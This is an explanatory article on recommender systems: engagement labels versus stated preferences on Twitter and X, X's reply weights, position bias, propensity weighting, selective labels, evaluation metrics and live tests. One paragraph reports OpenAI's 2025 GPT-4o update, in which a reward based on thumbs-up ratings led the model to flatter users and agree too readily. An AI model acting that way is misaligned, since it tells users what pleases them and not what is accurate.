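One way to test whether real feeds have this problem is to compare people's stated preferences, meaning what they say they want, with the revealed preferences that a platform infers from what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one on Twitter.

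The effects in the table are differences between the engagement-based and chronological feeds. They are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers varied within the chronological feed.

| What the users judged | Effect of engagement-based ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
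| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

A random draw of one tweet from each feed gives a rough idea of these sizes. If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean that the tweet from the engagement-based feed was the angrier of the two about 63% of the time. An effect of 0.06 would mean that the reader preferred the tweet from the engagement-based feed about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

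Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so their behaviour indicated that they preferred it. When asked, however, users rated its tweets only slightly higher overall than those in a feed of the latest tweets, and they rated its political tweets lower. This suggests that engagement was a better guide to what they wanted outside politics.

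Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by people's answers. They scored the twenty or so tweets that each person had judged 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing people more of their own side. These results come from a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked, so they might differ on a platform with thousands of candidate tweets.

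The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. They saw each feed at a single moment and judged about twenty tweets in a row, which is not how people normally read Twitter. The comparison still isolates the effect of the ranking better than most studies do, because each person judged both sets of tweets and didn't have to remember how either feed had made them feel.

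### Replies that run against people's values

The Twitter study compared engagement as a whole with what people said. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked at separate actions, and its results suggest that replies are the most misleading. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model that the researchers had trained on human judgements rated which values each post expressed.

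The researchers then measured how well each person's ranking of the values matched the ranking in various sets of posts. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. For posts from the accounts people followed, the average score was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. People had evidently chosen to follow accounts that broadly shared their values. For the values that X's ranking algorithm amplified from those same posts, the average was −0.150, which means the algorithm tended to promote posts whose values its users cared about less.

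The scores for amplified posts differed by party, as did those for what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds:

| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

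People reposted and liked posts that matched their values, but their replies were almost unrelated to their values and, among Democrats, went slightly more to posts that conflicted with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions, but in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count for 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest a loop in which a Democrat replies to a post to object to it, the model predicts more replies from her to such posts, the feed shows her more of them, and she objects again. In a second study, run as a check, the amplified posts again conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.199) but very slightly matched Republicans' (0.037).

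The data are consistent with this loop but cannot show that it exists, because the researchers only observed people. They recorded the replies after collecting the feeds, so those replies cannot have caused the amplification. The loop could explain it only if participants had already been replying in much the same way. The researchers also recorded just 961 interactions by 149 people, and the 6.8% that were replies come to about 65, which is very few for a comparison between parties. They call for a larger test that can establish the cause.

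The feed might also look like this for reasons unrelated to a person's own replies. It amplified posts expressing tradition and obedience to rules and demoted posts expressing caring. If X did this for everybody, and most people care more about kindness than about rules, the average score would be negative even if no one had replied to a post. Republicans would score higher than Democrats if they valued tradition more. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with, but declined to speculate further (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

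An experiment from the same autumn gives some support to these other explanations. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 election, with a language model playing each user. The accounts could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, but could not write replies. X's algorithmic feed still showed them more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did, and the increase in right-leaning posts occurred for both left-leaning and right-leaning simulated users. This kind of amplification therefore doesn't require an account to write replies. Other people's replies may still matter, since X's model learns from everyone, and simulated users may not behave like real ones.

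Some accounts of Epstein's study go further than its data. The figures for likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, suggest that people engaged more readily with agreeable posts than with ones they objected to. Stanford HAI's summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports the opposite. Readers of the summary alone might conclude that all engagement is a poor label, but the study gives builders reason to trust reposts and be wary of replies.

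X could test this by lowering the weight on replies for a random half of its users for a month and checking whether the values expressed in their feeds moved closer to their own.

### How X changed the weight on replies

X has changed that weight, though no outsider has seen a controlled comparison. After the study appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed in a post quoted by 404 Media that the algorithm had once favoured replies, but wrote that this was "no longer true". He said that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, posts that anger people to draw a response, and that the company knew angry replies led to more of it. So in July 2026 it "gave the reply predictor a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". According to Bier, this cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

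Bier's statement is better evidence for the loop than anything an outsider could collect, because he had access to X's data and was admitting to a fault in the company's product. It is weaker evidence that the change worked, since he gave no figures, did not define ragebait and did not mention a comparison group. The feed could also have changed for other reasons, including other updates that month. He had explained the change differently when X introduced it. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, he presented it as a way to make friends' responses more prominent, because the reply section had come to feel like a "battleground" full of strangers.

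In the published code, the weight of a reply rises from 5 to 20 for mutual followers, so it counts four times as much, as Malk notes in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*. Bier gave the multiple as 15, which may be the amount that X adds to the ordinary weight, since 5 + 15 = 20.

If the friend in the earlier example follows the viewer back, the change lifts the photo (Post A) above the stranger's provocation (Post B), which scored 0.239:

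A = (0.5 × 0.20) + (20 × 0.01) + (1 × 0.005) = 0.305

X has decided that a viewer's reply to a friend is better evidence of what she wants than a reply to a stranger. The model has learned nothing new about her, and its predictions are unchanged.

That is a reasonable guess about most friends, but the rule gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. If the friend had posted the provocation, with the same probabilities as Post B and a reply weight of 20, it would score 1.139, nearly four times as much as the photo. The change may therefore lead people to quarrel with friends instead of strangers, at least if their friends like to provoke.

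X has since built a rule for posts that seem to push people to reply. Its spam check labels these posts, and according to the company, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its rank. Mick found the rule in the code in December but could not confirm that X had switched it on. With this label, Post B's score under the August weights would fall from 0.239 to −0.061. But a provocative post that doesn't openly ask for replies might not be labelled, in which case its predicted replies would still count.

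### The case for trusting what people do

All of this evidence uses people's answers to questions as a standard for judging their actions, and there are good reasons to doubt the answers. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more. People can say they would like more serious journalism without spending an evening reading it, and someone who says in a survey that she values tolerance may be describing the person she hopes to be. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, stated preferences may fail to predict what people do, and people may also give the answers they think a researcher wants.

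People may also have good reasons to reply to posts they dislike. Someone who cares about refugees may want to see false claims about them so that she can correct them. Her replies would conflict with her values on Epstein's measure, yet she might be annoyed if X hid the posts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that commenting on an article may be more deliberate than clicking on it. This is compatible with the finding that replies match people's values less well than likes do, because someone can deliberately rebut a post without wanting to see more like it.

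Asking people for their opinion can go wrong too. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A thumbs-up is an explicit judgement, but people give it on the spot, when praise is still pleasant and nobody has yet acted on bad advice. The ratings recorded whether users approved of an answer, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the answer was good.

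In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained models to predict each answer, then randomly assigned 6,488 new people to be recommended an article that suited their actual preferences, one that suited their ideal preferences, or one picked at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have chosen different articles. Everyone read the recommended article, including those who had not chosen it. The ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

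| Outcome | Article for actual preferences | Article for ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The results support both sides. People chose the articles matched to their actual preferences more often and enjoyed them more, so their clicks were not simply mistakes they soon regretted. Yet they thought the articles matched to their ideal preferences had done them more good, and were willing to pay about 19% more per month for a service that recommended those articles.

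Both the "actual" preferences and most of the outcomes in the experiment were self-reported, so it does not cleanly compare what people say with what they do. Someone who has just read a worthy article about personal finance may feel obliged to say that it did her good. The likelihood of using the service again is probably the most useful measure for a company, because a defender of revealed preference can accept it too. Returning next month is also behaviour, and a person makes that choice away from the article that tempted her. In the experiment, clicks favoured one kind of article and the stated intention to return favoured the other, by a fairly small margin. Khambatta and colleagues did not track whether people actually came back.

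## Accounting for actions that could not be recorded

Whichever action a company uses as its label, its log has no rows for posts that the ranking system never showed. For posts the system did show, the log records a zero if the viewer didn't take the action. But some viewers didn't scroll far enough to notice the post, or had already read the same news in another one. A model that treats every zero as dislike will learn partly what people want and partly where the old system placed posts.

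An item's propensity is the probability that the platform showed it and the person noticed it, so that it could receive a label. If every item had the same propensity, the gaps in the log would matter little, because the recorded actions would be a fair sample of the ones people would have taken. But items the old system ranked highly have much higher propensities than the rest.

### Position bias

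People click most on the results at the top of a search page, both because those results are prominent and because they are typically the most relevant (Demsyn-Jones, 2022, *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*). Position bias is the effect of prominence alone. A log can't separate it from the effect of relevance if the search engine always puts its best results first.

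In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and measured how clicks changed, to test explanations of why a result's position affects its clicks. For the top few positions, the best explanation was a "cascade", in which users read from top to bottom and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result. Two simple explanations fitted the data poorly: that some users click on the first result whatever it is, and that attention just declines down the page.

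In a cascade model, people stop at the first result that satisfies them, so a result's clicks depend on the results above it. Suppose a result in second place would satisfy half of the people who read it. It gets clicks from 25% of visitors if the result above it also satisfies half its readers, but from only 5% if the result above satisfies 90%. The model probably fits feeds less well than searches, because people scrolling a feed don't usually stop at the first post they like.

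### Ratings that people never give

People also create gaps when they choose what to rate. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, imagine a film service where horror lovers give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, and romance lovers do the reverse. Most people watch and rate what they expect to like, so the log contains many fives and hardly any ones. A model that predicted five stars for every horror film and every romance would look nearly perfect on this log.

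To measure the damage, the researchers needed data in which they knew every rating. They took 100,000 real ratings of 1,683 films, used a model to fill in the missing ratings, and adjusted the results so that the mix of star ratings was realistic. Then they revealed about 5% of the ratings, in a pattern similar to that in the real data. A rating of four or five stars was 64 times as likely to be revealed as a one-star rating.

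They used the revealed ratings to score two faulty sets of predictions. Both sets wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of films, but users would have given those films one star in the first set and four stars in the second.

| Films wrongly predicted to get five stars | True average error | Error on the revealed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 |

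The predictions that would lead to recommending films people hate were about four times worse, but they looked almost sixteen times better when measured on the revealed ratings.

### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

Data are selectively labelled when past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court later finds out whether he returns for his hearing, but if the judge detains him, nobody finds out what he would have done.

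Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind ran into the same problem as a student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate small loans. He explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) that he could easily check the model's decision when it would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, because the repayment records showed which decision was right. He could not do this when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because the loan was never made and there was no repayment to record.

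It is risky to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same paperwork. Officers and judges may act on things they never write down, such as how someone answered a question. If those impressions are at all accurate, the people they turned away were riskier than their files suggest, and a model trained only on the people they approved will underestimate that risk.

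### Dividing by the propensity

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each recorded action by the probability that it could have occurred:

corrected rate = (1/n) × Σ (recorded action / propensity)

Here n is the number of showings, and a recorded action is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Suppose viewers always notice a post in the top slot and click on it in 10% of showings. They notice a post in slot five only 20% of the time and click on it in 4% of showings.

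| | Post in the top slot | Post in slot five |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Probability that the viewer notices it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Recorded clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Weight of each click | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 100 | 200 |
| Corrected click rate | 10% | 20% |

The order reverses. If 200 of the 1,000 viewers would click on the lower post on noticing it, and each has a one in five chance of noticing it, the log will record about 40 clicks. The formula counts each of these as five, to include the four that the post's position prevented. In general, the log records a possible click with probability q and the formula counts each recorded click as 1/q, so each possible click contributes q × 1/q = 1 on average. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) proves that the same reasoning works for training a ranker. Showings without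 a click add nothing to the sum, so engineers don't have to work out whether the viewer disliked the post or didn't notice it.

The calculation assumes that viewers who scroll as far as slot five have the same tastes as those who don't. It also doesn't change what a click means. If the lower post is a provocation, the corrected figure estimates how many people would click on it from a better position, including any who would regret it.

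When Schnabel and his co-authors applied these weights to the two sets of film predictions, the average estimates were 0.102 and 0.026, the same as the true errors. However, they had set the propensities themselves, an advantage few companies have.

### Estimating propensities

Engineers can estimate how position affects attention by moving the same result between positions. Say people click on a result 12% of the time in the top slot and 2.4% of the time after a random swap puts it in slot five. The ratio is 0.2, so people notice slot five a fifth as often as the top one. Ratios are enough for ranking, because multiplying every slot's probability of being noticed by the same number leaves the order of the results unchanged.

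Joachims and colleagues estimated propensities on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with the result at a random position among the first 21. The smallest propensity they found was about 0.12. They needed the swaps only for these estimates, and could then train on ordinary clicks.

Swapping search results to measure position bias gives some users a worse page. A ticket on Phabricator, Wikimedia's issue tracker, cites a test in which swapping only the second and third results reduced engagement. The second position still drew more clicks than the third in both groups, which showed position bias. A company can avoid these extra swaps by using rankings it has already varied for other reasons, such as in a trial of two rankers. But if the rankers moved a result because of something about the user or the moment, the comparison is no longer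 random.

Showing items at random also produces labels for items that the old system would have rejected. Because engineers choose the probabilities, they know them exactly. However, this method works less well with a large catalogue. Suppose a feed fills one showing in a hundred with a random choice from 2,000 candidates. In any one showing, a given post has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being chosen at random. The company would learn something about types of posts but almost nothing about any single post, and the random showings would probably be worse than usual.

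Even a small random sample can be useful for ratings. Suppose users have rated 2% of all possible songs, and one-star ratings are 10% of what they recorded but 50% of the ratings they give to random songs. The propensity of a one-star rating is then

0.10 × 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.004

Suppose 2% of all ratings are recorded, and five-star ratings are 30% of the recorded ratings but 10% of a random sample. The propensity of a five-star rating, meaning its probability of being recorded, is then 0.06. If the propensity of a one-star rating is 0.004, each recorded one-star rating should count 15 times as much as a recorded five-star rating.

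Schnabel and colleagues used this method on more than 300,000 ratings that Yahoo's users had given to songs they chose themselves. On ratings of randomly chosen songs, the weights reduced the average error from 1.15 stars to 0.81. Part of that gain may come from the random ratings themselves, because the researchers used 5% of them, or about 2,700, to estimate propensities, and the uncorrected model never had this information. In a second test, 290 people rated coats in an imitation online shop, and the researchers estimated propensities from facts about the people and the coats, without any random ratings. The error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86.

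Companies that have no random data often guess propensities. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), researchers commonly assume that an item's propensity is a simple function of its popularity, and setting appropriate values is still a major challenge. The assumption is convenient but doubtful, since an item may have many clicks either because many people saw it or because those who saw it liked it.

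### When the propensity is very small

The weights are correct on average, but a small propensity makes any single estimate unreliable. In the worked example, the standard error of the corrected rate for slot five is

5 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The estimate is therefore 20%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If everyone had noticed the post, the standard error would have been 1.3 points, and matching that from slot five would take six times as many showings. If the post were so far down that only one viewer in 200 noticed it, a thousand showings would produce one click on average, with a weight of 200. More than a third of the time there would be no clicks, and the estimate would be 0%. One click would give an estimate of 20%, and two would give 40%.

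The problem grows when engineers want to know how a whole page would perform. There are 1,860,480 ways to choose and order five posts out of 20, so even a system that picked pages at random would rarely show the one they want to evaluate. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the variance. Engineers can make assumptions about how people read a page, for example that each position works independently, and compute smaller weights for parts of the page. They can also use a "doubly robust" estimator, where a model first predicts every outcome and the weights apply only to its errors. If the predictions are fairly good, the errors are small, so multiplying them by large weights adds less variance.

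A cruder remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.25, each click in slot five counts as four instead of five, and the corrected rate is 16%. That is too low, but it varies less and still puts the posts in the right order. In simulations by Joachims and his co-authors, a model trained on uncorrected clicks beat the corrected model when clicks were few, and clipping improved the corrected model. With more clicks, the corrected model kept improving while the uncorrected one barely changed, because more data do not reduce position bias.

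They also found that overestimating a small propensity is safer than underestimating it. If engineers believe viewers notice slot five 40% of the time, the two posts in the example tie at 10%. If they believe 10%, the lower post's rate is estimated at 40%, double the true figure.

### When the propensity is zero

No weight can correct for an item that had no chance of being shown. If a feed always displays the 35 posts with the highest scores, the post in 36th place gets no clicks to multiply. The formula adds up only the recorded actions, so it undervalues a new ranker that would show such posts, and the error does not show in the result. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing methods become severely ineffective when the old system never varied its choices. Some methods penalise a new ranker for departing from the old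 one. This keeps the weights under control, but *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* (2026) notes that it may also limit how much the new ranker can improve.

Courts cannot release defendants at random to collect labels, but judges differ in how many people they release. Lakkaraju and her co-authors use these differences in a method they call contraction. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to return. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 15 fail to return. To compare a model with the stricter judge, the researchers have it detain the ten people it considers riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten had failed to return, the model's 80 releases include 12 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 15. The comparison is approximate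 because the model might have released some of the ten people the lenient judge detained. The method also can't test a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge did.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, also use differences between judges to correct for missing outcomes. A judge who released everybody would reveal the true rate of misconduct, so they base the correction on the range of release rates among New York City's bail judges. The correction removed the discrimination they measured and made their algorithms' predictions more accurate.

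When missing outcomes can't be recovered, researchers can still calculate how much they could change the result. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives upper and lower bounds. Suppose officers approved 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 60 of those 600 defaulted, a rate of 10%. A model would have approved 650 applicants, including 550 whom the officers approved, of whom 44 defaulted, and 100 whom the officers refused. The model's default rate would be 6.8% (44/650) if all of those 100 had repaid, and 22.2% (144/650) if none had. The officers' rate lies between these bounds, so we can't tell from these records whether the model's rate would be lower.

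In a randomised trial where some officers work with the model's advice and others without it, the lender can measure exactly how much the advice changes the quality of decisions, even though it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. This requires that an applicant's repayment depend only on whether he gets the loan, not on how the officer reached the decision. Data from two groups of officers with different approval habits also narrow the bounds on how well the model would perform alone.

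### Tests on two search engines

After estimating the propensities, Joachims and colleagues trained two rankers on 21 days of clicks from the search engine for scientific articles, one with propensity weights and one without. To compare two rankers, they mixed both sets of results on the same page and recorded which set got more clicks. The weighted ranker won 87 comparisons against the existing, hand-tuned ranker, lost 48 and tied 83. Against the unweighted ranker, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Chance would rarely produce such margins. But the test was small, and a hand-tuned formula is easier to beat than a large company's system.

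A much larger dataset gave a less favourable result. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several corrections on clicks from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and checked them against experts' ratings of the results for about 7,000 searches. The table shows three of the language models trained for the paper: one with no correction, one with inverse propensity weights, and a "two-tower" model, which learns the effects of position and relevance separately. The ranking score is higher when results that experts rated as relevant appear near the top.

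| Model | Ranking score from experts' ratings | Log loss on clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 7.251 | 0.227 |
| Two-tower | 7.456 | 0.218 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 6.296 | 0.222 |

Both corrections improved click prediction, but the weighted model ranked results worse than both the uncorrected model and a random order, which scored about 6.69. A different uncorrected model, trained to compare all the results on a page, scored highest of the models the researchers trained on clicks, at 8.478. Adding weights reduced its score to 7.450. BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, beat all the click-trained models.

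Position bias was present, since four ways of estimating it gave similar answers. Hager and colleagues offer several other explanations. The models learned from results that Baidu had placed in its top ten, but the experts also rated much less relevant pages, and they may have disagreed with users about what was relevant. Joachims and his co-authors judged success by clicks, so the two findings are compatible. A correction can recover the clicks that position prevented without bringing the ranking closer to an expert's opinion. The Baidu data cover only one search engine, and the researchers did not run a live test of their rankers.

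### Corrections without random swaps

Large companies now often have the model learn the effect of position during ordinary training. *Isotonic Layer* (Cheng and Tao, 2026) describes a version from LinkedIn. One part of the model estimates how relevant an item is. During training, a second part converts that estimate into a click probability for the position where the item appeared, with the constraint that higher relevance never lowers the probability. LinkedIn then removes the second part and ranks new items by the relevance estimate alone. Cheng and Tao prefer this to inverse propensity weights because it needs no randomised data or separate propensity estimates, and they report significant improvements in live tests.

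Such a model can still separate a post's appeal from the effect of its slot only if the same post, or posts much like it, appeared in different slots. Suppose one post always appeared in the top slot and got clicks in 10% of showings, while another always appeared in slot five and got clicks in 4%. Perhaps viewers notice slot five 20% of the time and click on the post in 20% of those cases. But they might instead notice it 40% of the time and click in 10% of those cases, or 80% and 5%. All three would produce the same log, however many times the posts were shown in those slots.

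Recent studies have found that two-tower models trained on a production system's clicks get worse as that system gets better at finding relevant items. One possible cause is lack of variation, since a good system puts similar items in similar places. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, 2025) reproduces the pattern but attributes it mainly to flawed simulations and to models that misrepresent how users behave. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) presents a two-stage correction that needs neither swaps nor propensities, and reports better rankings than existing methods on three benchmarks and a large industrial dataset.

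Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), engineers at Instagram, question how much a company should correct for. In *Baseline and Incremental*, they note that a predicted like partly reflects how often the viewer likes anything and how popular the post already is. Most published methods remove these influences. They instead keep the original prediction and add a second term for how far a post exceeds what they would expect from the viewer, the post or the other candidates. They tested six such terms on live traffic, comparing the two parts together with each part alone. Of 26 comparisons, 17 significantly favoured using both parts and one significantly favoured using a single part. The added term does not estimate a causal effect, so it does not replace a correction for position. But the result suggests that a post's popularity contains useful information about the post, which a builder would lose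 by treating all of it as bias.

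## Reading what a model's score shows and what it hides

After builders have chosen a label and corrected for missing labels, they need to know how well their model predicts the label they chose. They usually score the model on held-out data, in one of several ways. Suppose a feed shows posts 1,000 times and 60 of those showings draw replies.

### What the usual measures count

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels. If a predicted probability above one half counts as "yes", a model that never predicts a reply is right 940 times out of 1,000, or 94%. Precision and recall are more useful for rare actions. Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that were right, and recall is the share of actual replies that the model predicted.

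Log loss, the measure introduced with training, scores the probabilities themselves, and lower is better. The area under the curve, or AUC, scores only their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen showing with a reply got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen showing without one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

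Here are three invented models. The second singles out 100 showings, 30 of which drew replies, while the other 900 drew the remaining 30. The third halves each of the second model's predictions.

| Model's predictions | Accuracy | Log loss | AUC | Replies expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 for every showing | 94% | 0.227 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 0.30 for 100 showings, 0.033 for the rest | 94% | 0.193 | 0.71 | 60 |
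| 0.15 for 100 showings, 0.017 for the rest | 94% | 0.206 | 0.71 | 30 |

All three models have the same accuracy because none of them gives a reply a probability above one half. The first model is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between posts. The third ranks showings as well as the second, but its probabilities add up to half the actual number of replies.

That matters for a weighted sum like X's. In the earlier example, the stranger's provocation scored 0.239 and the friend's photo scored 0.155. If the model halved its reply probabilities for both posts, the photo would score higher, at 0.130 to 0.089, but the AUC for replies would not change.

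A measure of a ranked list should give more credit for the top places. The usual one is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each relevant item adds 1/log₂(position + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.43 in fourth. NDCG is this total divided by the best possible total. If a viewer replied to two of five posts and the model ranked them second and fourth, its NDCG is (0.63 + 0.43)/(1 + 0.63), or about 0.65. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten places.

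### Faults that the training and held-out data share

All these measures compare predictions with recorded labels. If the training and held-out labels share a fault, the model learns the fault and gets a higher score for reproducing it.

Suppose 40 of the 60 replies were angry, and only the other 20 came from people who wanted more posts of that kind. A model that picks out exactly the 60 showings that got replies has perfect precision and recall for "will reply", but its precision for "wants more of this" is 20/60, or 33%. A second model might pick out the 20 showings that got friendly replies and 40 where the viewer enjoyed the post without replying. Its precision would be 33% for replies and 100% for what people wanted. A team that chose between the models by their held-out scores for predicting replies would discard the second one.

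More data from the same log won't expose the problem, because about two thirds of the new replies will be angry too. The team needs a different label for at least some of the showings, just as Hager and colleagues needed experts' ratings to check the Baidu rankers.

### Splits that let the future into training

A held-out score can also be too high if the builders assign rows to the training and held-out sets at random, which is the simplest way to divide the data. Suppose a news story breaks at nine and draws thousands of replies by noon. After a random split, the training set contains many of the noon replies, and the held-out set contains some of the showings from nine. The model does well on those early showings because it was trained on the later replies, which would not be available at nine in real use.

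A temporal split avoids this by training on everything before a chosen date and testing on what came after. *Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that this method is sounder because it matches the real task of predicting from past behaviour. However, a temporal split is not always possible.

Many researchers use a compromise called leave-one-out, which holds back each person's last action for testing and trains on the rest. This keeps each person's actions in order but ignores when different people acted relative to each other. If Ann's last purchase was in March and Ben went on buying until December, the model is tested on Ann's March purchase after learning from Ben's December purchases. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) checked 75 papers on recommenders that predict a person's next action, all from three leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 77.3%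 used leave-one-out splits and only 16% used a common cut-off date.

The damage from leakage depends on how long a period the data cover. Amazon's reviews of beauty products, a standard test set, span about twelve years, so the leaked information may be years ahead of the action the model has to predict. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) found little sign of the problem in a dataset covering just 18 days. Gusak and colleagues found that the choice of split can change which model comes first, so leakage can distort comparisons between models as well as their individual scores. Splitting by date usually leaves fewer people to test on and removes the most recent behaviour from training, but it is still the closest approximation to real use, according to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026).

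### Gains that vanish in live use

Offline scores are computed from a log, while online or live results come from people using the running system. A model with a better offline score often does no better live. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reviews published comparisons of the two and finds that, in most of them, the model that was most accurate offline neither had the most success online nor seemed more accurate to users. It cites eight works with this finding and gives three examples where offline scores did predict the outcome.

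The Netflix Prize is the best-known example, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. The measure was root mean squared error, which is roughly the average error in stars, with large errors counting for more. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* gives the example of an algorithm that predicts three stars when the true rating is four, an error of one. In July 2009, the winning team reached an error of 0.8567 on ratings that only Netflix had seen, 10.06% better than the score of about 0.95 for Netflix's own system.

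Netflix never used the blend of hundreds of models that won its $1 million contest. FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) quotes the company as saying that the added accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix had measured that accuracy offline, so the blend did not fail a live test. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* reports that Netflix did put two algorithms from earlier in the contest into production, after adapting them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million. Together they had an error of 0.88, so roughly three quarters of the improvement reached customers. The remaining quarter would have reduced the error by about 0.02 of a star, and by then Netflix's business and the kinds of recommendation it needed had changed.

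### What a live test fixes

An A/B test assigns users at random to the old system or the new one and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups must come from the change. The new model also gets labels for the posts it chooses, including posts the old system would never have shown, and no future data can leak into its training.

Such tests can detect very small effects. *SWIM* (2026) reports one on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app whose main feed has more than 400 million daily users. For seven days, a new method chose which list of videos to show for 5% of the traffic. Time in the app rose by 0.351%, which is about 25 seconds a day for someone who spends two hours there. A measure of whether people came back within the week rose by 0.048%, and the margin of error only just excluded zero.

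A week is a normal length for a test. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who said tests typically last between three days and three months. An earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most tests ran for two weeks or less. All the experts at the workshop agreed that their companies care about outcomes over a quarter or a year, which can't be measured in a test of a week or two.

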